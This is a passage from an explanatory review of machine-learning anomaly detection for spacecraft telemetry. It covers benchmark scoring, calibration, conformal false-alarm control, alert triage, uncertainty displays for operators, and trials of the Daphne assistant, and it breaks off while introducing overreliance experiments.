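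ATHMoS analyses parameters one at a time, so it cannot detect a broken relationship between them, as Schefels, Ben Salem and colleagues note in *Explaining Satellite Anomalies* (2025). They are testing methods that analyse several parameters together, along with the commands sent during ground contacts. Explaining the results is harder, since operators need to know what caused an anomaly before they can act.

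EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, has shown that analysing several telemetry parameters together can be useful. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025) looked for small debris impacts on the two Sentinel-3 Earth-observation satellites. Their tool reported a possible impact only when at least seven of 13 attitude-control parameters were unusual during the same orbit. It found all five impacts that engineers had suspected between April 2019 and June 2024, plus nine weaker candidates that nobody has confirmed and that could be false alarms.

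### ESA's anomaly benchmark

Comparing detectors is difficult when each team tests its own on private data. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides real telemetry from ESA missions, with anomalies labelled by engineers and machine-learning specialists. The benchmark uses two missions, with over 700 million data points each. ESA removed the mission and parameter names, so a detector cannot use knowledge of the spacecraft's physics.

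Mission 1 covers 14 years and contains 118 anomalies and 78 "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. Mission 2 covers 3.5 years and contains 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. Developers train the detector on the first half of each mission and test it on the second, so it is never trained on data recorded after the events it must detect.

Labelling the anomalies took a lot of work because ESA's anomaly reports usually gave only approximate times and a few of the affected channels, and often left out familiar anomalies. The machine-learning team went through the signals again and found anomalies that the operators had overlooked, but some labelling errors probably remain.

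The main score treats each anomaly as one event, whether it lasts a minute or a month. A detector gets credit for an event if any part of its alert overlaps with it. Precision *P* is the share of alerts that match a labelled event, and recall *R* is the share of labelled events that the detector finds. The score combines them:

F₀.₅ = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

This formula gives precision more weight than recall. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.78, while one with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.55. ESA's engineers wanted this weighting because false alarms take time to investigate and discourage people from using a tool.

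If detectors were scored only by event, one that raised a continuous alarm for the whole mission would overlap with every anomaly and get a perfect score. The benchmark prevents this by multiplying precision by the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged. That share is zero for a continuous alarm, so the score is zero too.

| Detector | Data | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
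| Best in Kotowski and colleagues | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Best in Kotowski and colleagues | Mission 1, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Best in Kotowski and colleagues | Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Best in Kotowski and colleagues | Mission 2, all channels | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

The best detector on Mission 1 was an adapted version of Hundman's detector. Its score fell from 0.786 to 0.061 when it had to monitor all the channels, because each additional channel is another source of false alarms. The full benchmark has only 58 monitored channels for this mission, whereas a real spacecraft may have thousands.

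These scores also give detectors credit for flagging planned events. None of the tested algorithms could tell an anomaly from a rare nominal event, so the main results count both as correct detections. The 0.949 on Mission 2 came mostly from sudden, obvious changes that operators would have expected. On Mission 1, this scoring lowered the best detector's result. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only real anomalies, its score rose to 0.968, which is possible only if it found at least 86% of them. Most of the events it missed under the main scoring were ones that operators would not want an alarm for.

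Results improved in 2026, although the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, using all the channels and no labels. The detector retrains every month on the previous month's data, so a new mission could start using it in its second month. An earlier industrial system cited in the paper scored lower on Mission 1 (0.424) but higher on Mission 2 (0.882).

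The detector is less ready for a control room than one might think from its scores. It found only 41% of the events on Mission 1. On Mission 2 it flagged about 20% of normal time, which would be hard for an operator to tolerate. Alcarria and colleagues also chose a different type of model for each mission after studying that mission's complete data, which a team with a new spacecraft could not do.

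*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score of 0.781 on all Mission 1 channels, using a neural network that learns which channels are related and was trained on labelled anomalies. The score leaves out the correction for flagging normal time. The paper's reported accuracy also does not follow from its formula, and its results for another network are identical on two different missions. The 0.781 is therefore weak evidence that the method is better.

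Even the definition of an event varies. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) merges anomalies less than 60 seconds apart and gives credit for slightly early alerts, while Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart. ESA's public competition on the Mission 1 data again counted anomalies and rare nominal events alike, according to *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026). A team choosing a detector for its control room would learn more from a separate score for real anomalies and a count of false alarms per week.

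### Marking a warning as normal

Many warnings are mathematically correct but useless to an operator. Trollope and colleagues call such detections "paranoid". On one Sentinel-3 satellite, EUMETSAT's detector flagged more than 30% of a week's orbits because a regulated voltage had changed. In those orbits, the readings were a quarter of a millivolt lower for about 4% of the time.

ATHMoS lets an engineer relabel a warning of this kind as normal. Once someone verifies the new label, ATHMoS adds the data to its monthly model the following night and to its yearly model the following weekend. One label usually changes little, but after enough similar ones, ATHMoS stops flagging the behaviour. Hundman's system corrects false warnings less selectively. If users mark several warnings on a channel as false, engineers can set a minimum score near the highest score among those warnings. The system then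 ignores every warning on that channel that scores below the minimum, whatever its cause.

Relabelling therefore affects future warnings as well as past ones, and it can hide a fault. In November 2020, a temperature sensor on the outside of Sentinel-3A began to give wrong readings, probably because it had come loose. Every two months, the satellite turned to observe the Moon for calibration, and these turns loosened the sensor further. The fault became obvious only on 16 May 2022, but EUMETSAT's detector could identify the change from the beginning.

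Trollope and colleagues doubt that this early warning would have helped. The readings soon returned to their usual range, and spacecraft temperatures commonly rise a little with age, so they think engineers would probably have dismissed the warning and added the odd winter readings to the training data. The detector would then not have flagged similar readings in 2021 and early 2022, and the team would have found the fault no sooner than it would have without the detector. This account is speculative but plausible, because each step would have seemed reasonable at the time.

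Automatic retraining carries the same risk without anyone making a decision. ATHMoS keeps high-priority anomalies out of its training data, but a fault that develops slowly enough may never reach high priority, in which case its data become part of the model's definition of normal.

Correcting for expected changes before calculating the score can reduce the risk, because it leaves engineers fewer warnings to relabel. EUMETSAT tried this on a temperature that had risen as the satellite aged. The detector flagged all 5,198 orbits in the test without the correction and 461 with it, only one of those at the most serious level. In a test of a more elaborate correction, the most serious warnings fell from 1,290 to one, which engineers confirmed was real.

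A second person needs to check the remaining labels. Helmsauer and colleagues require manual verification but do not specify who does it. A sensible choice would be the engineer responsible for the subsystem or, if that engineer proposed the label, a colleague who knows the same equipment. The reviewer should see the original data and the proposed explanation. Instead of "looks normal", the explanation should give a specific reason, such as "temperature rose during a planned heater test", that the reviewer can check against the command history.

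Helmsauer and colleagues do not describe a way to reverse a label either, so a mistake could stay in the yearly model until the data are a year old. To correct the mistake, the team would have to restore the original label, retrain both models without the affected data and run the detector again over the period since the mistake. It would also need a record of who changed the label, when and why, and a copy of the model from before the change. GSOC's planned second copy of ATHMoS, which would run new versions alongside the old one, could also show which warnings disappear after a batch of relabelling.

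Labels can also become wrong later. Qian, DeJong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting and Classifying Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence* that teams reclassify anomalies as they learn more about their causes, and that a software update can make an old category obsolete. A "normal" label should therefore have a review date, and the team should check it sooner if the same behaviour becomes stronger or more frequent. In 2025, ATHMoS had no function for the opposite correction, marking apparently normal data as anomalous to keep them out of training, but its developers planned to add one.

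## Giving a warning a probability and setting the alarm threshold

Harmless events can produce high novelty scores, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a fault. A lunar eclipse, for example, produces an "anomaly" in telemetry, as Hudgins pointed out in *Operational Use of Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020). To turn the score into a probability, a team has to know how often past telemetry windows with similar scores contained a real fault. If 1,000 earlier windows scored about 0.9 and three contained a real fault, the chance of a fault is about 0.3%.

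### Fitting scores to past outcomes

Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, tried the two usual ways of doing this on simulated data from an electric valve in a rocket engine. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

where *s* is the score and a program chooses *a* and *b* so that *p* agrees as closely as possible with the labelled outcomes. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. If 4% of the windows scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 were faulty, but only 2% of an equal number scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, it merges the two groups and gives both a probability of 3%.

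Both methods need labelled examples that were not used to train the detector, and Basora and colleagues suggest setting aside about 20% of the data for this. A mission with ten recorded faults has very little data for fitting either curve.

A reliability diagram shows whether the probabilities are right. The team groups past warnings by stated probability and plots the share in each group that turned out to be real. If the tool is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal, so about one in five warnings marked 20% are real. Small groups are hard to judge because even a well-calibrated tool could easily produce anywhere from zero to four real faults among ten warnings marked 20%.

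The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reduces the check to one number. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the warning was real and 0 if it was not, so lower is better. An older version of the score runs from 0 to 2, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a useful way to split the score:

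Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how well the tool separates warnings likely to be real from the rest. Uncertainty depends only on how common real faults are.

A tool might mark 50 warnings at 20%, of which ten are real, and another 50 at 60%, of which 20 are real. Its Brier score would be 0.22, which is its reliability term (0.02) minus its resolution (0.01) plus the uncertainty (0.21). Marking all 100 warnings at 30% would score slightly better, at 0.21, but wouldn't help engineers choose between them. Correcting the 60% label to 40% would lower the tool's score to 0.20.

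When events are rare, even a useless forecast gets a low (good) Brier score. *Decision Readouts for Text-Mediated Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested two models on video data in which 5% of the cases were anomalies. Using text summaries of the videos, the models scored between 0.07 and 0.10, worse than the 0.05 for a forecast of zero every time. A Brier score for a telemetry detector therefore means little without the score of a constant forecast for comparison.

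Calibration can also stop working when faults become more or less common. Basora and colleagues measured the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a test where 75% of the windows were faulty, as in the calibration data, isotonic regression reduced the gap from 0.041 to 0.008. In a second test, where only 14% were faulty, the gap was 0.403. Removing the longest type of simulated run restored the original share of faulty windows, and the problem disappeared.

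If the new share of faults is known, a team can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of a fault in general / old odds of a fault in general)

A calibrated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a fault were 3 to 1 in the calibration data and 14 to 86 in the second test, so the corrected odds are 9 × (14/86) / 3, or about 0.49, which is a probability of 33%. This correction assumes that faults and normal behaviour each look the same as they did in the calibration data and only their proportions have changed. It also requires an estimate of how common faults are in service, which Basora and colleagues expect to be difficult to get.

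### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can control false alarms without any labelled faults. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain the procedure in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. The team trains a detector on one set of normal data, then scores a separate calibration set of *n* normal windows. When a new window arrives, the program counts how many calibration scores are at least as high and calculates a p-value:

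p-value = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 calibration windows scored at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. If the team raises an alert only when the p-value is 0.1% or less, a normal window will cause an alert at most 0.1% of the time.

The guarantee rests on an argument about ranks, which *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out. If the new window is normal and the windows are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new window's score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. This is true however the detector works, so the guarantee holds even for a poor detector, which may find hardly any faults.

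A p-value of 0.1% means that normal data would look at least this unusual only 0.1% of the time. It does not mean a 99.9% chance of a fault, because that chance also depends on how often faults happen.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a strict threshold needs a lot of data. A detector that produces 48 windows a day for each parameter, as ATHMoS does, needs three weeks of a parameter's normal data for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and almost six years for 0.001%. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can fit a smooth curve to the scores and extrapolate to smaller p-values, but the guarantee no longer applies to them.

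Unnoticed faults in the calibration set can cause the alarm to miss later ones. Suppose 20 of 999 supposedly normal windows contain an old fault with very high scores. If the same fault returns with similar scores, it will get a p-value of at least 2.1%, and an alarm set at 0.1% will not go off.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, but a mission has only one. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a stricter correction that gives, for example, 90% confidence that the p-values are valid for the set in use, though it makes the detector miss more anomalies.

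The same ranking argument can limit other errors. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to choose when to alert a crew so that the rate of missed dangers stays below a chosen level. To limit missed faults this way, a spacecraft team would need recorded faults to calibrate on, and most teams have recorded only a few.

### Drift, ageing and new operating modes

Telemetry breaks the exchangeability condition because the order of the data matters. Neighbouring windows resemble each other, the seasons change, parts age, and an instrument that switches to standby may cool down.

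Basora and colleagues used a conformal threshold to find data unlike anything in training. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% per window, but acknowledged that the statistical guarantee did not hold because windows from the same run depend on each other. Each run also contains many windows, any of which can cause a false alarm. For one class of fault that the detector had trained on, nine of 60 runs had at least one window above the threshold. The team eventually required more than 100 such windows before marking a run as unfamiliar.

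Ageing can make old calibration data useless. For the Sentinel-3 temperature that Trollope and colleagues corrected for ageing, the orbit averages from early 2024 did not overlap with those from 2017. A conformal threshold based on the 2017 averages, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would have flagged nearly all of the 1,290 orbits in the 2024 test instead of the expected 13 or so.

Weighting can help when only the mix of conditions has changed. For example, if a satellite spends more of this month in sunlight than it did during calibration, the program can give the sunlit calibration windows more weight so that the old data match the new mix. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), this restores the guarantee when the correct weights are known, but in practice a team has to estimate them. Weighting could not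 have helped with the Sentinel-3 temperature, because the 2017 data contained no readings in the new range.

Another option is to keep recalibrating. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses recent prediction errors to learn how much weight to give past data. This suits a signal that drifts harmlessly, but like ATHMoS's automatic retraining, it could come to treat a slow fault as normal. *Context-Aware Online Conformal Anomaly Detection with Prediction-Powered Data Acquisition* (2025) notes that current methods need a continuous supply of fresh normal data to keep their guarantees. On a spacecraft, an engineer has to confirm that the data are normal.

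A team can at least test whether the old calibration still fits. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total that starts at 1 and changes with each new p-value. In one version, a p-value of 1% multiplies the total by five, a p-value of 25% leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 100% halves it. As long as the p-values behave as expected for unchanged data, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the total reaches 100, the team has good reason to recalibrate, but must still find out whether the spacecraft has aged, changed mode or developed a fault.

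On real telemetry, a detector's false-alarm rate can be far from its target. Alcarria and colleagues used a different statistical method, which fits a curve to the highest 2% of recent scores and sets a threshold that 1% of scores should exceed. They warned that the 1% was a target and not a guaranteed false-alarm rate. On ESA's benchmark, their detector flagged 2.3% of normal time for Mission 1 and 20% for Mission 2. Their program also limits changes in the threshold to 5% a month, so it adapts slowly when the telemetry changes.

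### Why most alerts are false

Even a detector that keeps to its false-alarm rate can bury a team in alerts. With 1,000 parameters and 48 windows a day, roughly the scale of the system that Helmsauer and colleagues run, a detector produces 48,000 scores a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 48 false alerts. Suppose that there is one real fault a month and the detector always finds it:

| False-alarm rate per score | False alerts a day | False alerts in 30 days | Real alerts |
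|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 | 1,440 | 1 in 1,441 |
| 0.01% | 4.8 | 144 | 1 in 145 |
| 0.001% | 0.48 | 14.4 | about 1 in 15 |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of ATHMoS's performance, because ATHMoS also requires a sustained deviation before it gives an alert high priority. Overlapping windows are also not independent, and one harmless disturbance can raise the scores of several windows and parameters at once. False alerts would therefore come in bursts, with quiet days in between, though the average would still be 48 a day.

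The last row is also optimistic, because a detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more faults. If it found only half of the real faults at 0.001%, about one alert in 30 would be real.

A team can also limit the share of alerts that are false, rather than the rate of false alarms per window. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kα*/*m*, where *α* is the permitted share of false alerts. It then flags the *k* windows with the smallest p-values. In an example using public Space Shuttle data and a 20% limit, Hennhöfer and colleagues found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the alerts were false.

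They used 1,000 calibration scores, which would be far too few to detect a single unusual window among 48,000. That window would need a p-value of at most 0.2/48,000, which requires about 240,000 calibration windows, or almost 14 years of data from one parameter. With 1,000, the procedure could flag windows only if at least 240 of them had the smallest possible p-value on the same day.

### When a warning is worth investigating

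A warning that is probably false can still deserve attention. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is real, *C* the cost of investigating it and *L* the loss that an investigation would prevent if it is real. Ignoring the warning has an expected cost of *pL*, and investigating it costs *C*. The team should therefore investigate when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If an investigation takes four engineer-hours and would prevent a loss equivalent to 400 hours, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being real is above 1%. An alert with a one in 15 chance is well above that threshold, even though most such alerts are false. Checking them all would take about 62 hours a month and save 400. An alert with a one in 1,441 chance is well below the threshold, and checking all of those would take 5,764 hours to save the same 400.

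*L* should include only what the investigation would save. If engineers could prevent the damage only half the time, *L* would fall to 200 hours and the threshold would rise to 2%. If an ordinary limit alarm would catch the same fault in time, an earlier warning might save almost nothing. But if the spacecraft is at risk, *L* could be 40,000 hours or more, and even the alerts with a one in 1,441 chance would be worth checking.

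The rule also doesn't include the number of engineers available. Checking 48 alerts a day would take 192 hours, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts. A team with fewer people should start with the alerts that have the highest *pL*/*C*, because checking those prevents the most expected loss per hour of work.

For software that acts during a launch, the threshold may need to be much higher. Basora and colleagues treated false alarms as worse than missed faults and set the probability threshold for their valve detector at 75%. Raising it to 92% reduced the false alarms in their tests from 21 to one but increased the share of faulty runs the detector missed from about 30% to 40%.

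When costs are hard to estimate, a team can set targets for precision and for the share of faults found. Basora, Demange-Chryst and colleagues (2026) did this for the same kind of valve in *Uncertainty-Aware and Risk-Controlled Identification of Abnormal Parametric Changes*. Their targets were 90% precision and detection of 70% of faults. Their program tried 200 thresholds and kept only those that would meet both targets with 90% confidence, based on the calibration data. In the main test, the detector had 94% precision and found 80% of the faults. On a second dataset with a different mix of faults and normal runs, the figures were 93% and 73%.

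The detector met its targets, but on simulated data in which about 85% or more of the runs were faulty. In the second test, it raised false alarms on 6% of normal runs. If only one run in 1,000 were faulty and everything else stayed the same, about one alert in 83 would be real. The averages also hide large differences between faults. The detector missed 51% of the runs with abnormal dry friction in the main test and 69% in the second, and the researchers left out two other fault types because they looked too much like normal behaviour.

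### Reducing the number of alerts

Requiring corroboration, as ATHMoS does, can reduce false alarms. *Nowcasting Solar Energetic Particle Events for Mars Missions* (2025) tested radiation warnings based on readings taken every 15 minutes. In deep space, warnings based on a single reading produced no false alarms once the threshold was 15% above background. When two readings in a row had to exceed the threshold, 9% was enough. The system could therefore respond to weaker events, but each warning came one reading later.

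Corroboration is weaker when the readings share data. Two independent windows, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would both raise a false alarm only one time in a million. But neighbouring ATHMoS windows overlap, so one glitch can easily affect both. Requiring corroboration can also hide a very brief fault or, if several sensors have to agree, a fault that affects only one.

Grouping combines alerts that probably have the same cause. If cooling stops in one of Sentinel-3's instruments, temperatures change across the whole spacecraft, and gas released by the warming instrument pushes on the satellite enough to change the speeds of its reaction wheels. Trollope and colleagues therefore treat some parameters as "influencers" and others as "followers", and their tool leaves out a follower's alerts while its influencer behaves unusually. This makes the original cause easier to see, but it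 could hide a wheel fault that began at the same time. A safer display would keep the grouped alerts available and show the team how many there are.

Planned operations can suppress alerts in a similar way. When another Sentinel-3 instrument returns from standby, its temperature takes longer to recover than its mode indicator, so the tool uses the team's schedule to ignore the whole period. The schedule also helps the tool tell commanded changes from uncommanded ones. But a heater that failed during the planned operation might go unnoticed until the period ended.

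Alerts can also be ranked or filtered by operational relevance. *Embedding Machine-Learned Anomaly Detection into Relevance-Driven Mission Operations Workflows* (Bellomi, Guzzo and Zuccoli, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this. Fixed rules combine its anomaly scores with the spacecraft's operating mode and scheduled activities, and pass on only events with a real operational impact. Operators do not see the scores directly. The developers say this reduced false escalations and investigation time in representative small-satellite scenarios, but they give no figures.

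A filter like this can hide a fault that nobody thought to write a rule for. For example, a rule that ignores odd battery readings during an eclipse would remove many false alarms, but an eclipse is when a weak battery is most likely to show a problem. Ranking is less risky than filtering because the low-ranked alerts stay on the list, and a team can check a random sample each week to see what it is missing.

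A program abstains when it gives no verdict on data unlike anything in its training set. In a 2026 study by Basora and colleagues, the program removed such runs before looking for faults. It wrongly removed 5% of familiar runs in the main test and 4% in the second, below the permitted 10%. It caught 89% of the artificial unfamiliar runs on average, though this varied considerably between repetitions. The reported precision and detection rate for faults apply only to the remaining runs.

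The data the program sets aside when it abstains could easily include a new kind of spacecraft fault, so an engineer has to look at them. If the control centre records them as "no alert", abstention will hide these new faults.

A tool can also abstain partly, by listing several possible faults when it cannot narrow them to one. In the 2026 study, the list contained the true fault 99% of the time, against a target of 90%. For 64% of false alerts, the list included "normal", which would at least give the engineer a reason to doubt the alert.

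## Showing uncertainty to operators

An operator sees a warning as a few words, numbers or colours on a console. Even if the probability behind it is well calibrated, operators may misread a poor display, or it may lack the information they need to decide what to check next.

Suppose that a satellite's battery reaches 24 °C, which is three degrees warmer than expected but still below its limit of 30 °C. The satellite may be spending more time in sunlight, the temperature sensor may have drifted, or the battery heater may be stuck on. A console could show this invented warning in any of these ways:

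| Format | Text on the console |
|---|---|
| Single probability | Battery temperature high. Chance of a heater fault: 20%. |
| Interval | Battery temperature 24 °C. Forecast for next contact: 27 °C (90% interval: 23 to 31 °C). Limit: 30 °C. |
| Ranked causes with evidence | **More sunlight, 50%:** the temperature rises mostly in the sunlit part of the orbit. **Sensor drift, 20%:** a neighbouring sensor has risen by only 1 °C. **Heater stuck on, 20%:** the last heater-current reading is six hours old. **Unknown cause, 10%.** |

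### What each format is good for

An operator can read a single probability quickly and use it to sort warnings or compare it with the team's threshold for investigating. But the probability does not show how many similar cases it is based on or what to check next.

A frequency, such as "20 of 100 similar warnings were heater faults", shows how many past cases the number is based on. The operator can ask whether those 100 cases resemble this one. They might not if most date from when the battery was new.

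An interval helps with planning because the operator can compare it with the limit and ask for an extra ground contact if the battery might get too hot. Operators can easily misread every value in the interval as equally likely. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 30 °C in this example is only about 11%, even though the limit is inside the interval.

Verbal labels such as "possible heater fault" are easy to say over a voice link and avoid false precision, but one operator may take "possible" to mean 10% and another 50%. A team can reduce the confusion by agreeing on a range of probabilities for each word.

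Colour and transparency let an operator scan hundreds of parameters at once. However, operators are used to red meaning danger, so they may read a red mark that means "very uncertain" as "very hot". If the console fades uncertain warnings, operators can easily overlook them, including any about a serious fault.

Ranked causes are more useful for deciding what to do next. In the battery example, a fresh reading of the heater current would help distinguish a heater fault from the other explanations. But the operator may settle on the first cause listed, or assume the list includes the right one.

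Supporting evidence lets the operator check the tool's reasoning, but a selective list can make a weak diagnosis look strong. The display should therefore include evidence against each possible cause, and it should show the source and age of all evidence. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) proposes a system for crews far from Earth that tracks possible causes, the source of each piece of evidence and the remaining uncertainty. In one scenario, which draws on a false ammonia alarm on the International Space Station, suspected contamination keeps the crew out of the area they need to investigate, so a robot collects evidence there.

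If the system explicitly shows "unknown", the operator knows to go back to the telemetry or call a specialist, as long as the display does not look like "no fault found". It is hard to justify a specific probability for "unknown", such as the 10% in the example, because a fault that has never happened before has no past cases to count.

### Experiments with different displays

Older experiments suggest that the choice between words, pictures and numbers may matter less than how finely the display divides the probability scale. In *Displaying uncertainty* (Bisantz and colleagues, 2005), participants bought simulated stocks after seeing the chance that each would be profitable, shown as blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference, but participants did better when the display had more steps. Operators would do worse with a console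 that showed only "low", "medium" and "high", since it could put 35% and 60% in the same group.

Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used a game in which participants had to decide which approaching objects were missiles and which were birds or planes. Participants performed best when they could switch between displays, and adding numbers to the icons had little effect.

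When people could see probabilities, as numbers or as degrees of transparency, they also fired earlier, while objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. A similar change in a control room could lead operators to respond earlier to real faults but also to respond unnecessarily more often. Both sets of experiments used simple tasks, so they are weak evidence about how engineers would read a spacecraft console.

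University of Colorado researchers tested displays on a more realistic task in *Impacts of 3D visualizations and virtual reality in display designs* (2025), in which 33 people monitored a simulated satellite as it approached a piece of debris. Two of the three displays showed the uncertainty in 3D, as a tube that widened along the satellite's predicted path and an ellipsoid around the debris. If the shapes overlapped, the objects might collide. The overlap was yellow if more sensor data were coming and red if not, so the colour showed whether waiting could help.

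The experiment measured situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The 3D drawings improved understanding and anticipation compared with a display of text and plots. Showing them in a virtual-reality headset did not help further and made it harder to notice basic facts. None of the displays changed participants' workload. The drawings also showed the satellites and their orbits, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of displaying uncertainty from the effect of seeing the scene in 3D.

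*Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* (Buchner, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 45 people from the university campus supervised a similar approach and could also act on the uncertainty. They could choose when to fire the thrusters, abort the approach, or turn on a light that made the position estimate more certain but drained the battery.

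The 3D displays improved performance only in the hard trials. In the others, many participants already had the highest possible score, so they had little room to improve. This time the experiment found no significant difference in situation awareness, workload or number of collisions. The evidence supports showing complicated orbital motion in 3D, but gives little reason to show a battery temperature that way.

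### Daphne in the laboratory and in a NASA habitat

The most relevant series of experiments on AI advice uses Daphne, an assistant that researchers at Texas A&M University built for astronauts too far from Earth to wait for help. It monitors life-support telemetry such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. When a value leaves its normal range, Daphne compares the readings with the signatures of known faults, suggests causes and retrieves the procedures for fixing them.

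Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution*, gave 12 participants five simulated anomalies to resolve with the assistant, Daphne, and five without it. With Daphne, they resolved more anomalies in less time and reported a lower workload. Their total situation awareness score did not change significantly, although the subscores for understanding and for demands on attention improved.

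A conference abstract, *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, gives figures with standard errors for what appears to be the same trial.

| Measure | With Daphne | Without Daphne | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 45.5 ± 6.7 | 66.0 ± 4.8 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness score | 5.2 ± 0.6 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 0.052 |

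The share of anomalies resolved rose from 54% to 82%. This gain and the fall in workload are each about one standard deviation, a large effect, but with only 12 participants their true size is uncertain. If the researchers used a paired *t*-test, the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.2 extra anomalies resolved out of five. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful improvement in situation awareness.

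The benefit did not carry over to more experienced people in a more realistic setting. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the team also tested Daphne in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days to simulate a space mission. The eight crews included engineers, pilots and other professionals. Daphne did not significantly change how long the crews took to resolve anomalies.

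Daniel Selva, who leads the project, discussed possible reasons on the podcast This Week in Space (2025). The HERA crews had more experience and training, and they had weeks to get used to the equipment instead of about two hours. They also had a better alternative to Daphne, a one-page emergency chart that matched symptoms to causes and procedures, while the students working without Daphne had to search a manual of about ten pages. Selva suspects that a chart is good enough, and perhaps faster, for simple or recurring faults, and that an assistant will be more useful for complex or unfamiliar ones.

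This explanation is plausible, but the two settings differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Giving the emergency chart to students in the laboratory would be a simple test. If Daphne's advantage disappeared, the original trial would mostly have shown that Daphne was faster than a manual.

Lower trust among professionals is another possible explanation, but there is little evidence for it. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) reports average trust scores of 30.7 for the 12 laboratory participants and 26.0 for 16 HERA participants working alone. The difference is 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. When the HERA participants worked in groups, their average was 30.6.

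The laboratory participants are imperfect stand-ins for flight controllers. They were graduate students with an average age of about 25 and varying knowledge of aerospace engineering. A spacecraft operations engineer may have spent years on one subsystem and can call on colleagues who know the others. Experience also seems to affect attitudes towards AI. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2026), students were more willing than experienced controllers to use AI and expected it to have a greater effect on their work.

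The simulated faults are an even bigger limitation. Most had a known signature and a written procedure, like a failure of the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air, whereas XMM-Newton's engineers could only suspect what had caused their wheel friction. Selva's team added some simultaneous and cascading failures to make the task harder, but everyone knew that no lives were at risk. The experiments are good evidence that Daphne can help novices find and follow a procedure, but we can learn little from them about how much it would help an experienced controller with a new fault.

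### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. To measure them, an experimenter needs to know which recommendations were correct:

Overreliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

Underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

A team needs both figures, because overall accuracy can hide large differences. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. An operator who accepts all of them is right 80% of the time, with an overreliance rate of 100%. Another operator catches 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations but rejects 10 of the right ones. This operator is also right 80% of the time, but has an overreliance rate of 50% and an underreliance rate of 12.5%. If wrong advice could lead someone to waste propellant,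 the team might much prefer the second operator's mistakes.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), a tool recommended one vehicle for a mission as Plan A and offered another as Plan B. Participants had to accept Plan A or choose Plan B.

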